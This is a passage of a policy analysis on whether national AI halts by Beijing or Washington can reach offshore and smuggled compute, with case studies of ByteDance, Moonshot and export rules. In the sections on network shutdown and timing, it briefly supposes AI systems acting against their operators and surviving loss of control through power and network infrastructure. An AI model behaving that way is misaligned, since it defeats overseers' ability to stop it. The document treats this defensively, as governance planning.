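# AI compute that China and the United States hold abroad or on the gray market, and what it does to a national halt

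## What a national halt reaches and what lies outside it

A national halt is a government's order that the companies under its authority stop training or operating AI systems, altogether or above some size threshold. Much of the writing on halts concerns something broader. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, proposes an "Off Switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a legitimate authority, such as the US government or the UN Security Council, to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. A national halt is easier to start because one government can order it alone, but it stops only the machines that government can reach.

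Suppose that Beijing orders a halt while a Chinese company is six weeks into a training run on Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Chinese police can enter the company's headquarters but not the data centre, which is under Malaysian law and draws no power from Chinese power stations. Another company may own the servers, and the chips come from a US supplier under US export rules. Beijing can tell the company's managers to end the run, and they would probably obey, but Chinese inspectors can't visit the site to check. The arrangement is common. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity outside China in November 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) described Malaysian data centre projects that depend on Chinese demand.

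A government's reach over a cluster is its ability to make that cluster stop, whether through territory, a company, a contract, a supplier or a network. Reach comes in degrees, and two governments can have it over the same machines.

### The machines and how to count them

The machines in question are accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Operators mount them in servers and join the servers with fast links into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. To train a model, the cluster adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer questions and carry out tasks.

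A halt can stop training more easily than it can stop the use of a finished model. A training run near the frontier uses many linked chips for a long time, which makes it conspicuous and easy to interrupt (though engineers save copies of the weights as they go, and can resume from the last copy on another cluster). A finished model needs far fewer chips per copy, and the copies can run in many places at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would apply only to training above a threshold of computation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that restricting training comes too late for a model that already exists, so a government worried about such a model has to restrict inference, which means finding much smaller clusters.

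Chips differ so much in power that a simple count means little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, a measure that excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. On that basis, six A100s, from the generation before the H100, equal 1.9 H100e, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.5 H100e for one B200, from the later Blackwell generation.

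US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The agency that writes and enforces those rules is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets list each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The strictest category of control begins at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800,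 more than three times that threshold. Ten thousand H100e have a combined TPP of roughly 158 million.

Both units measure only arithmetic. They are a fair guide to training capacity but a worse one to inference, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. New chips can thus run more copies of a model than old chips with the same total H100e.

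The main concern for anyone planning a halt is frontier-relevant compute, meaning enough linked chips to train a model near the leading edge within months, or to run many copies of one. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, equivalent to between 5,000 and 6,000 H100s. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model, but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one.

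### Why Chinese firms rent abroad and why smuggling pays

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for advanced chips bound for China. A year later it introduced total processing performance (TPP) thresholds, extended the controls to many more countries, and denied the easier licence terms in those countries to any buyer with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In April 2025 the Commerce Department added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. Washington lifted that restriction in July 2025, but according to Epoch AI, China then restricted H20 imports itself. In January 2026 the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register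 (2026) include a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume sold to US customers. Tan calls Beijing's response lukewarm.

These controls covered the sale of chips but mostly not their remote use. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent remote access to the same chips from someone who had bought them lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for large arrangements of this kind in November 2026. Companies that want the chips in China can buy from smugglers. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a dealer in Shenzhen can earn that markup while most of the legal risk falls on whoever gets the chips out of another country.

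### Five ways to stop a cluster

The most direct way to shut down a data centre is through the host state, the country where it stands, which can cut the power, seal the building or send police to switch off the servers. Barnett and colleagues regard this as technically fairly simple as long as the AI runs only in data centres and has not spread to personal computers. The host state needs the data centre's address, legal authority to act and perhaps a few hours, allowing for backup generators. It may be unwilling to act, though, because data centres bring in investment. Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of it since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same report shows that a foreign government can sometimes act through the host state, since Malaysia told its data centres to follow Washington's rules.

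In the Malaysian example, Beijing can best enforce a halt through the company that uses the chips. Its managers, staff and bank accounts are in China, and one of its engineers can end a training job remotely within minutes. The government needs to know where the chips are only to catch a company that disobeys, for instance one that declares a cluster in Malaysia but not another that a foreign subsidiary rents.

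A government can also go to the data centre's operator or owner, who can suspend the customer's account or switch off its racks. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) calls the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives the operator's home government a legal claim over a data centre abroad. The paper distinguishes this claim from control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. The operator must also know which customer to cut off. Tan notes that shell companies can hide the real tenant, virtual private networks can disguise where the tenant is, and the tenant can spread workloads over several clusters so that none looks large. Cloud providers can technically monitor what their customers run, but generally say they don't. They also have revenue at stake, since many Chinese customers have reserved capacity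 for five to seven years. An operator that broke such a contract at a foreign government's request, without an order from its own government, would presumably face a claim for damages.

It is mainly Washington that can act through the chip supplier, because the US government licenses the chips' sale. The supplier can refuse new hardware, repairs, technical support and software updates, and Nvidia has recently used some of this power. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that the company had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) covered a stop on deliveries to those four countries. Such measures are effective at limiting growth but do little to stop a cluster that is already running,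 which may continue for months or years with the parts and software it has. A remote off switch inside the chip would make it possible to stop such a cluster, but Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-enabled controls as low in technological readiness, a grade they reserve for techniques without a working prototype.

The remaining way is through the network. China can block traffic between its territory and a data centre in Malaysia, and Malaysia can cut the data centre's lines. Cutting the network is useful support for the other measures but a poor substitute for them. A Chinese block keeps people in China from using a model that runs abroad and cuts engineers there off from their computing job, but the job can continue unattended until it finishes or crashes, and engineers who fly to Malaysia can steer it from there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergencies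 in which people can no longer control an AI system, lists network and power infrastructure among the things such a system needs to function at global scale. It adds that some of these things are enough on their own for the system to survive locally, so responders have to contain it at both levels.

### Knowledge, legal authority and time

Authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, so Barnett and colleagues consider chip location a basic requirement of most plans. They see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Chips that report their own position are much further off. Shipment records also fail where they would be most useful, when somebody diverts legally sold chips to a forbidden destination, because the paper trail then ends at a false buyer. US companies and officials hold most of these records,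 so Beijing has to rely largely on what Chinese firms tell it about the chips they rent.

Legal authority for a halt is limited. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal means of interrupting AI agents, finds no instrument in force that addresses the infrastructure layer, meaning compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design for a halt "in a safe state", but it gives no authority the power to order a running system into that state. The study recommends emergency legislation and an interruption plan, made before deployment and binding on every party whose cooperation a stop requires, because no single party controls all the places where the stop has to happen. This legal gap is probably more serious for Washington, where a company can challenge a doubtful order in court, than for Beijing. The Chinese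 government has already pushed its technology companies towards domestic chips, but that was a change in purchasing over many months and is weak evidence of how quickly a company would abandon a valuable training run.

How much time a government has depends on why it wants the halt. If an AI system is acting against its operators, only measures that work within hours are useful. Those are an order to the user company, help from a willing operator, or action by the host state's police. If the aim is to slow a race, a two-week delay is tolerable because a large training run lasts for months. A foreign government can take as long as it likes to respond to a request. Pressure through the chip supplier is too slow to stop an AI system that is acting against its operators, but it may still help slow a race.

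### What "outside domestic reach" can mean

A government can have firm control over a cluster in one respect and none in another. The table shows which state is best placed to use each of the five ways in the main cases.

| Way of stopping the cluster | Chinese firm renting chips in Malaysia | Smuggled chips inside China | US company's cluster in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | China | The Gulf host state |
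| User company | China | China | United States |
| Operator or owner | The operator's home state, and Malaysia | China | The host state, the United States or both |
| Chip supplier | United States | United States, but weakly: there is no lawful customer to cut off | United States |
| Network | Malaysia at the site, China at its own border | China | The host state at the site, the United States at its own end |

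Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are offshore compute, meaning chips located outside the country whose companies use them. Beijing can order the companies to stop using these chips, but because the chips are outside Chinese territory, it relies on the companies to obey. If a company cheats, Beijing needs help from Malaysia or the data center operator to stop the chips.

Gray-market compute consists of chips obtained in breach of US export controls. Once these chips are in a Chinese data centre, Washington can prosecute the smugglers it catches, but it cannot shut the chips down. Beijing can, because they are on Chinese soil, so they should not be counted as compute that escapes a Chinese halt. Beijing's difficulty is finding them, since buyers had strong reasons to hide the purchase from Nvidia and US investigators, and may have left few records for Chinese officials either.

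The reverse can happen on US soil. Before the November 2026 rule, BIS had few tools against a Chinese company that rented chips in an American data centre because, as Tan explains, selling chips to a US company operating in the United States is not an export. But American government still had its ordinary powers over the building, its power supply and its operator.

Residual compute is whatever is still running after a government has enforced its halt order as far as it can. For a Chinese halt, this includes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, but only where the users disobey and the hosts, operators and suppliers do not step in. It also includes any chips in China that the authorities fail to find.

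## ByteDance's rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia without owning them. Most of the parties to the deal are publicly known, which is unusual for such a lease, so it is a good case for examining who could shut the chips down.

### Who owns, houses, powers and uses the chips

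Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore, buys and operates the servers. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set Aolani up in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, so the B200 plan enlarged an existing arrangement. The new servers were to come from Aivres, a company that assembles them around Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* put the order at 500 racks of a type called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 H100e per B200, the sum is:

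500 racks × 72 chips = 36,000 B200s

36,000 B200s × 2.5 = 90,000 H100e

The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 for each chip and its share of the rack. The cluster would have about sixteen times the capacity that INF Tech used in Indonesia. Its theoretical peak is about 1.8 × 10²⁰ dense 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieved a third of that, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in three months. The three-month total is roughly the scale of the largest known training runs of 2025. It is probably smaller than the largest runs of late 2026, but still large enough to be relevant to frontier development.

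Press accounts of the deal don't name the building or its electricity supplier. A rack of this type draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 60 megawatts (MW) before cooling. If the site is on the Malay Peninsula, its power comes over the grid of Tenaga Nasional, a utility in which Malaysian state funds hold large stakes. Malaysian officials who knew the address would have little trouble cutting off the site's power.

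ByteDance gets only computing time. Aolani told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research and development outside China and for its customers abroad, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue. It has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so some of the people running jobs on the cluster may work outside China.

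### What Aolani had built by late 2026

The March reports described a plan. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* gave the cost if "the plan goes through", and said Aolani was then operating about $100 million of hardware, 4% of that cost.

In a September company statement, Aolani announced 22,000 more chips for two sites in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia*, 2026). That implies about 26,000 chips that Aolani had already installed or expected to install by then. The statement did not give the number running or mention ByteDance. A month later, Aolani put its 2026 commitments in Malaysia at about 80 MW (Xinhua, *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity*, 2026). That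 is enough for all 500 racks with some room for cooling, although a company can commit to space long before it fills it. The same announcement covered letters of intent for another 500 MW from the second half of 2027.

The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reported in November that lenders had stopped work on a loan for chips that ByteDance would use remotely. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) listed a loan of the same size to Aolani among those facing extra questions from banks. At $70,000 a chip, $480 million would buy about 6,900 chips. The loan was either for part of the original cluster that still lacked financing or for the later expansion.

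So ByteDance's share of Aolani's machines in late 2026 could be anywhere from the hardware in place in March to about 26,000 chips, or 65,000 H100e if all were B200s. The 90,000 H100e figure is best treated as a plan that Aolani had probably not completed.

### The other leases

Chinese companies were training in Malaysia well before this deal. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal story from June 2025 about four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips. The trip apparently broke no law. Blocking network traffic would do little to stop a determined company, because it could carry even a very large training set in a few suitcases.

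In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, were increasingly training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reports that the companies train on Nvidia chips abroad, then bring the finished weights home and run them in China on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Chinese users' private data cannot leave the country, so any further training on it has to happen in China. This split complicates a Chinese halt because Beijing has full physical control over much of the inference, while the next model is trained abroad.

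The Aolani cluster may not be ByteDance's largest in the region. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, ranks ByteDance as the biggest customer of Oracle, the US software and cloud company. A rough forecast made before the summer of 2026 put the two companies' largest joint cluster, also in Southeast Asia, at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip with about the same 8-bit speed as the B200, so this would be about 625,000 H100e, or seven times the Aolani plan. The forecast could be much too high and Oracle would still supply ByteDance with more compute than Aolani.

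ByteDance also rents chips outside Asia, and not always under its own name. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced a lease in Norway to Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring supplied 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites a later Financial Times report that valued Nscale's leases to Chinese companies, including ByteDance, at about $3 billion.

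*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the broadest count, a New York Times review of investment filings, trade records and industry data on 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The newspaper found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, about a third. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into such companies by the end of September 2026.

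That figure counts buildings, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. A site with one small Chinese tenant counts the same as a site built for ByteDance, and the count could miss a tenant that rents through an unfamiliar subsidiary. For Malaysia alone, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about half of 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs shopping and social media applications, which a halt on AI would not affect.

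### What Kuala Lumpur can do

As the host state, Malaysia has the most direct means of stopping the Aolani cluster, such as cutting its power or ordering the staff on site to shut it down. It has no say over Nvidia, and little leverage over ByteDance beyond any local business the company wants to keep.

Malaysian officials lack information above all. Teoh notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't oblige data centres to disclose their end users. An inspector in the right hall would find Aolani's racks, but nothing on them would show that the work belonged to ByteDance. This hardly matters for a deal that newspapers around the world have covered, but it would make a few hundred servers rented through a subsidiary hard to find.

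Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to take US AI chips out of the country. The government introduced the rule after allegations that smugglers were moving chips through Malaysia, but it would also help in a halt, because the owner of a stopped cluster couldn't lawfully ship the chips to a third country without a permit and start again there. The rule doesn't limit what the chips compute while they stay in Malaysia, so an official who wanted to shut down a law-abiding tenant would need some other legal ground or the operator's consent.

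Events in November 2026 suggest how quickly the Malaysian government acts when a foreign power wants something. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspected of diverting chips to China. He said Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry was reviewing customs records and denied having cleared the company. According to Reuters, Johari told data centre operators on 18 November to comply with Washington's new chip rules, though he still wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. Washington put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on 24 November. By the next day, according to Mustaffa, the ministry had assigned Malaysia's investment agency to tell operators not to host, lease space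 to or serve any of the seven.

The cut-off notice came two weeks after "no request" and about a day after Washington acted formally. This is the best available evidence that Malaysia would help stop a cluster quickly, but it has limits. The notice named a handful of companies and came through an agency whose job is to attract investment. There are no reports yet of anyone switching off a server because of it. Malaysian operators also had an obvious reason to obey, since they need Nvidia's chips.

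If Beijing asked Malaysia to stop a ByteDance training run, it couldn't threaten the chip supply as Washington could. But Chinese investors accounted for around RM38 billion (about US$9 billion) of Malaysia's approved investments in the first nine months of 2026, against RM60 billion from the United States. Malaysia also has little reason to protect the run from ByteDance's own government. The likely objections are the lost rent and the precedent of closing a lawful business at a foreign ministry's request. Neither seems strong enough to prevent cooperation in an emergency, but either could easily delay it by a week.

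### What Washington can do

Washington can influence Aolani mainly through Nvidia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reports that in March Nvidia had no objection to the ByteDance arrangement and considered it consistent with US rules. Aolani has been an Nvidia cloud partner since 2023, and their September agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support. Because Aolani depends on Nvidia for chips, partner status and part of its creditworthiness, it would find it hard to refuse Nvidia's requests.

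The deal is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's cap on its partners' Chinese business, which Teoh gives as 49% of services offered. If ByteDance used 36,000 of Aolani's planned 48,000 chips, its share would be 75%. Aolani would need about 73,000 chips in total to bring that share under the cap. These figures count chips, but Nvidia may measure revenue, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Unless Aolani signs up many customers from outside China, it may have to shrink ByteDance's allotment even if no government orders it to.

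Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in the region about a temporary suspension of shipments, which could delay the 22,000 chips due in early 2027. Nvidia has also said that it will require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. The software would help a government find a cluster but not stop it. Washington will gain a stronger legal tool in February 2027, when the new US licence rule takes full effect and it can refuse a data centre permission to keep serving a large Chinese customer. The banks paused the $480 million loan within days of the rule's announcement, so lenders can also hold back an unfinished cluster.

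The US government has some leverage over the cluster's user as well, because ByteDance employs AI researchers in San Jose and Seattle. The government could forbid them to work on the cluster, but the Singapore team could carry on without them.

If the operator is American, as Oracle is, a lawful order from Washington to its management could cut off ByteDance's access within hours, wherever the servers stood, unless the host state objected. Washington has less leverage through American owners of data centre buildings. Bain Capital, a US investment firm, helped establish Bridge Data Centres, which opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. A landlord can refuse to renew a lease or can slow an expansion, but it usually doesn't run the customer's servers. If the forecast for the Oracle cluster was even roughly right, Washington can stop more of ByteDance's offshore compute by direct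 order than Beijing can stop without ByteDance's help.

### What Beijing can order ByteDance to do

If China blocked network traffic at its own border, ByteDance's engineers in Singapore would stay connected to the Malaysian site. Aolani has no publicly reported Chinese parent that Beijing could pressure. DayOne, which 中财网 calls ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, is more exposed because GDS, a large Chinese data centre company, kept a 25% stake in it. That stake is large enough for Beijing to press DayOne through GDS, but hardly enough for GDS to control the company.

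Beijing is in a strong position to give orders to ByteDance itself. The case of Manus, an AI agent start-up, is good evidence that a Singapore address doesn't put a company with Chinese roots beyond Beijing's orders. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) sets out the sequence. Manus developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks, prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that the deal was off. ByteDance, with its headquarters in Beijing, has much more to lose than Manus had. The eight months between the two announcements are a poor guide to how quickly ByteDance would end a training job, since a sale takes far longer to unwind.

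Two sets of rules from 2026 add to this hold. The State Council's regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. According to GMT8 Press' *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI*, companies need authorisation before they export restricted technologies, services or related data, and they may not avoid this requirement by posting staff abroad or giving technical guidance or training there. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published draft changes to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026).

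As 荣 explains the draft, a large model's core technology is restricted if the model uses at least 10²⁶ operations of computation, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the global top ten for capability. The completed Aolani cluster could push a model past the computation threshold in about three weeks. Exporting includes selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of the company to foreigners. It also includes substantial local deployment abroad of a restricted model that isn't public. Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces is exempt, as is technology that a company has already released as open source.

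If ByteDance trained a restricted model in China and copied the weights to Aolani's servers in Malaysia, that would seem to be local deployment and need a licence. If a customer in Kuala Lumpur used the same model on a server in China, the exemption would apply. The rules are harder to apply to a model that ByteDance's Singapore team trains on Aolani's chips from the start, because its weights were never in China to be exported. Code and know-how may have left China, and the July rules on staff and technical guidance seem to cover some of that, but ByteDance would have plenty of room to dispute how far they apply.

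Both sets of rules let Beijing refuse permission before a model or method goes abroad. As Chinese and foreign commentators describe them, neither lets it order a system that is already running to stop. A halt would need a separate order, which Beijing could probably issue quickly. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that the commerce ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list on 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump's executive order against TikTok. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

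The October draft may be more useful for the information it gives officials. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the final list is pending, and DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI developers, did so within a week. On the first day of a halt, a government would badly want a register of models deployed abroad. But this register wouldn't list rented chips, and a company that trained a model from scratch in Malaysia might have nothing to enter.

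If ByteDance hid a lease, Beijing would have trouble finding it. A subsidiary such as Spring can sign the contract, Malaysian data centres needn't disclose the user, and ByteDance could pay the bill from its foreign revenue without money leaving a Chinese bank. ByteDance still seems unlikely to defy Beijing openly, because its founders, managers and main business are so exposed to the Chinese state. It is easier to imagine partial compliance, in which Beijing orders a halt and the teams in China stop, but the Singapore lab carries on because it serves customers outside China and its managers read the order as a domestic one. To prevent that, the order would have to name foreign subsidiaries and rented chips, and require ByteDance to hand over its leases and the operators' usage records.

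## Moonshot in Thailand and Tencent in Japan

ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia has a named operator and a widely reported contract. Other Chinese companies' use of chips abroad is less well documented, and the host countries differ a good deal in how easily they could find and stop a cluster. Two of these companies are Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, and Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat.

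### Kimi K3 and the accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone can download and run its weights. Moonshot ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*.

Outside assessments of K3 were less favorable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best US models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models overall, and at least four. A government that wanted to halt frontier AI would still want to know which chips had produced K3.

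Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is an Nvidia product that pairs Blackwell chips with an Nvidia processor. *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story in The Standard, treats the acquired servers as the ones in Thailand, but Kratsios's wording leaves open where those servers are.

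The difference matters legally because in July 2026 Moonshot needed a US licence to acquire the servers but not to rent time on someone else's. Ferreira (2026) points out in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that if Moonshot brought servers into China, it also evaded China's own import controls. Moonshot would then have had a reason to hide the servers from Beijing as well as Washington.

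Kratsios published no evidence and did not name the Thai party. He also accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, K3's scores are a poorer guide to how much compute Moonshot had.

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded when reporters asked about the accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "entirely unfounded". China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised open models like Kimi and urged the US not to ban them, but those comments don't address the chips.

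### Which chips trained K3

*Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*, in The Information, cites three people who said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. That supports part of what Kratsios wrote, but not the part about Thailand.

Bloomberg then reported that Moonshot had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Rooprai, writing for Reuters, which could not confirm the report, relayed that these were older Hopper chips, separate from the Blackwells Moonshot could access through Southeast Asia. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the Alibaba chips were H200s. Alibaba called the H200 claim "completely groundless" but, as The Next Web notes, did not deny the arrangement itself. Bloomberg's source for the Southeast Asian access didn't specify whether Moonshot rented or bought the Blackwells.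 Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* sums up the position fairly: "Nobody knows what trained breakout AI model Kimi K3".

A rough calculation shows that the Alibaba chips could have been enough. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. K3 activates 104.2 billion of its parameters per token, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the main run took:

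6 × 104.2 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. At a third of that speed, 20,000 H200s would finish the run in about 17 days. H20s are also Hopper chips but have only about 15% of the speed, so if Alibaba supplied those instead, the run would take nearly four months. Experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning would add to both times, perhaps by a lot. Still, Moonshot could plausibly have trained K3 without any chips in Thailand. It may have used the Thai chips for much of the work, for a few experiments, or not at all.

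It is also unclear where the Alibaba chips are. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad and re-leased them to customers in China, according to The Next Web. So Moonshot could have trained K3 abroad without signing a foreign contract, and an official who searched only Moonshot's own leases would not find those chips.

### Running K3 after its release

By late July Moonshot was so short of computing power that it paused new subscriptions, and it was looking for chips both to serve users and to train its next model. In November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company wanted remote access to chips in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. Later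 that month, after Washington announced its new licence rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The best documentary evidence concerns a small cluster inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing records, seen by Bloomberg, for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. Moonshot reportedly agreed in August to rent them for $64.8 million from a company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the records and denies any business relationship with the company. Nvidia said that the firms involved were not its customers and received no support from it.

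At eight chips per server, the Qingyang cluster has 256 B300s, or about 640 H100e. Repeating the K3 run on it would take around 17 months. But one server can hold a copy of K3 in memory at four bits per parameter, so the cluster could run about 32 copies, each serving many users. The lease dates from after K3's release, so these servers can't have trained it and are no evidence for or against the claim about Thailand.

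A halt order to Moonshot could end the company's own service and its work on the next model, K4. It couldn't recall K3, because the weights have been free to download since late July and anyone with a suitable server can run them.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security's two lists

BIS was already formally investigating in July whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were getting advanced US chips, a spokesperson told The Information (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips*). On 7 August Bloomberg reported that the agency's enforcement arm was conducting a wider review of how Chinese AI firms get access to Nvidia hardware overseas. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the review began a few days after Kratsios's post, which Kratsios had not coordinated with the Commerce Department.

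The reviewers were listing the countries where black markets move restricted chips into China and, separately, the countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. The first list was ordinary enforcement work, but the second was unusual because remote use was legal and BIS had built its powers around the movement of goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those powers to cloud computing. Commerce had shelved a draft rule, prompted by fears of diversion, that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

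The remote-use list is the more valuable one for a Chinese halt, because it is roughly the list of host states whose help Beijing might need. But Washington holds the list, and a country's name isn't enough for officials to find a building or a tenant. It is a little worrying that the agency that licenses these chips was still drawing up such a list in the summer of 2026.

### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

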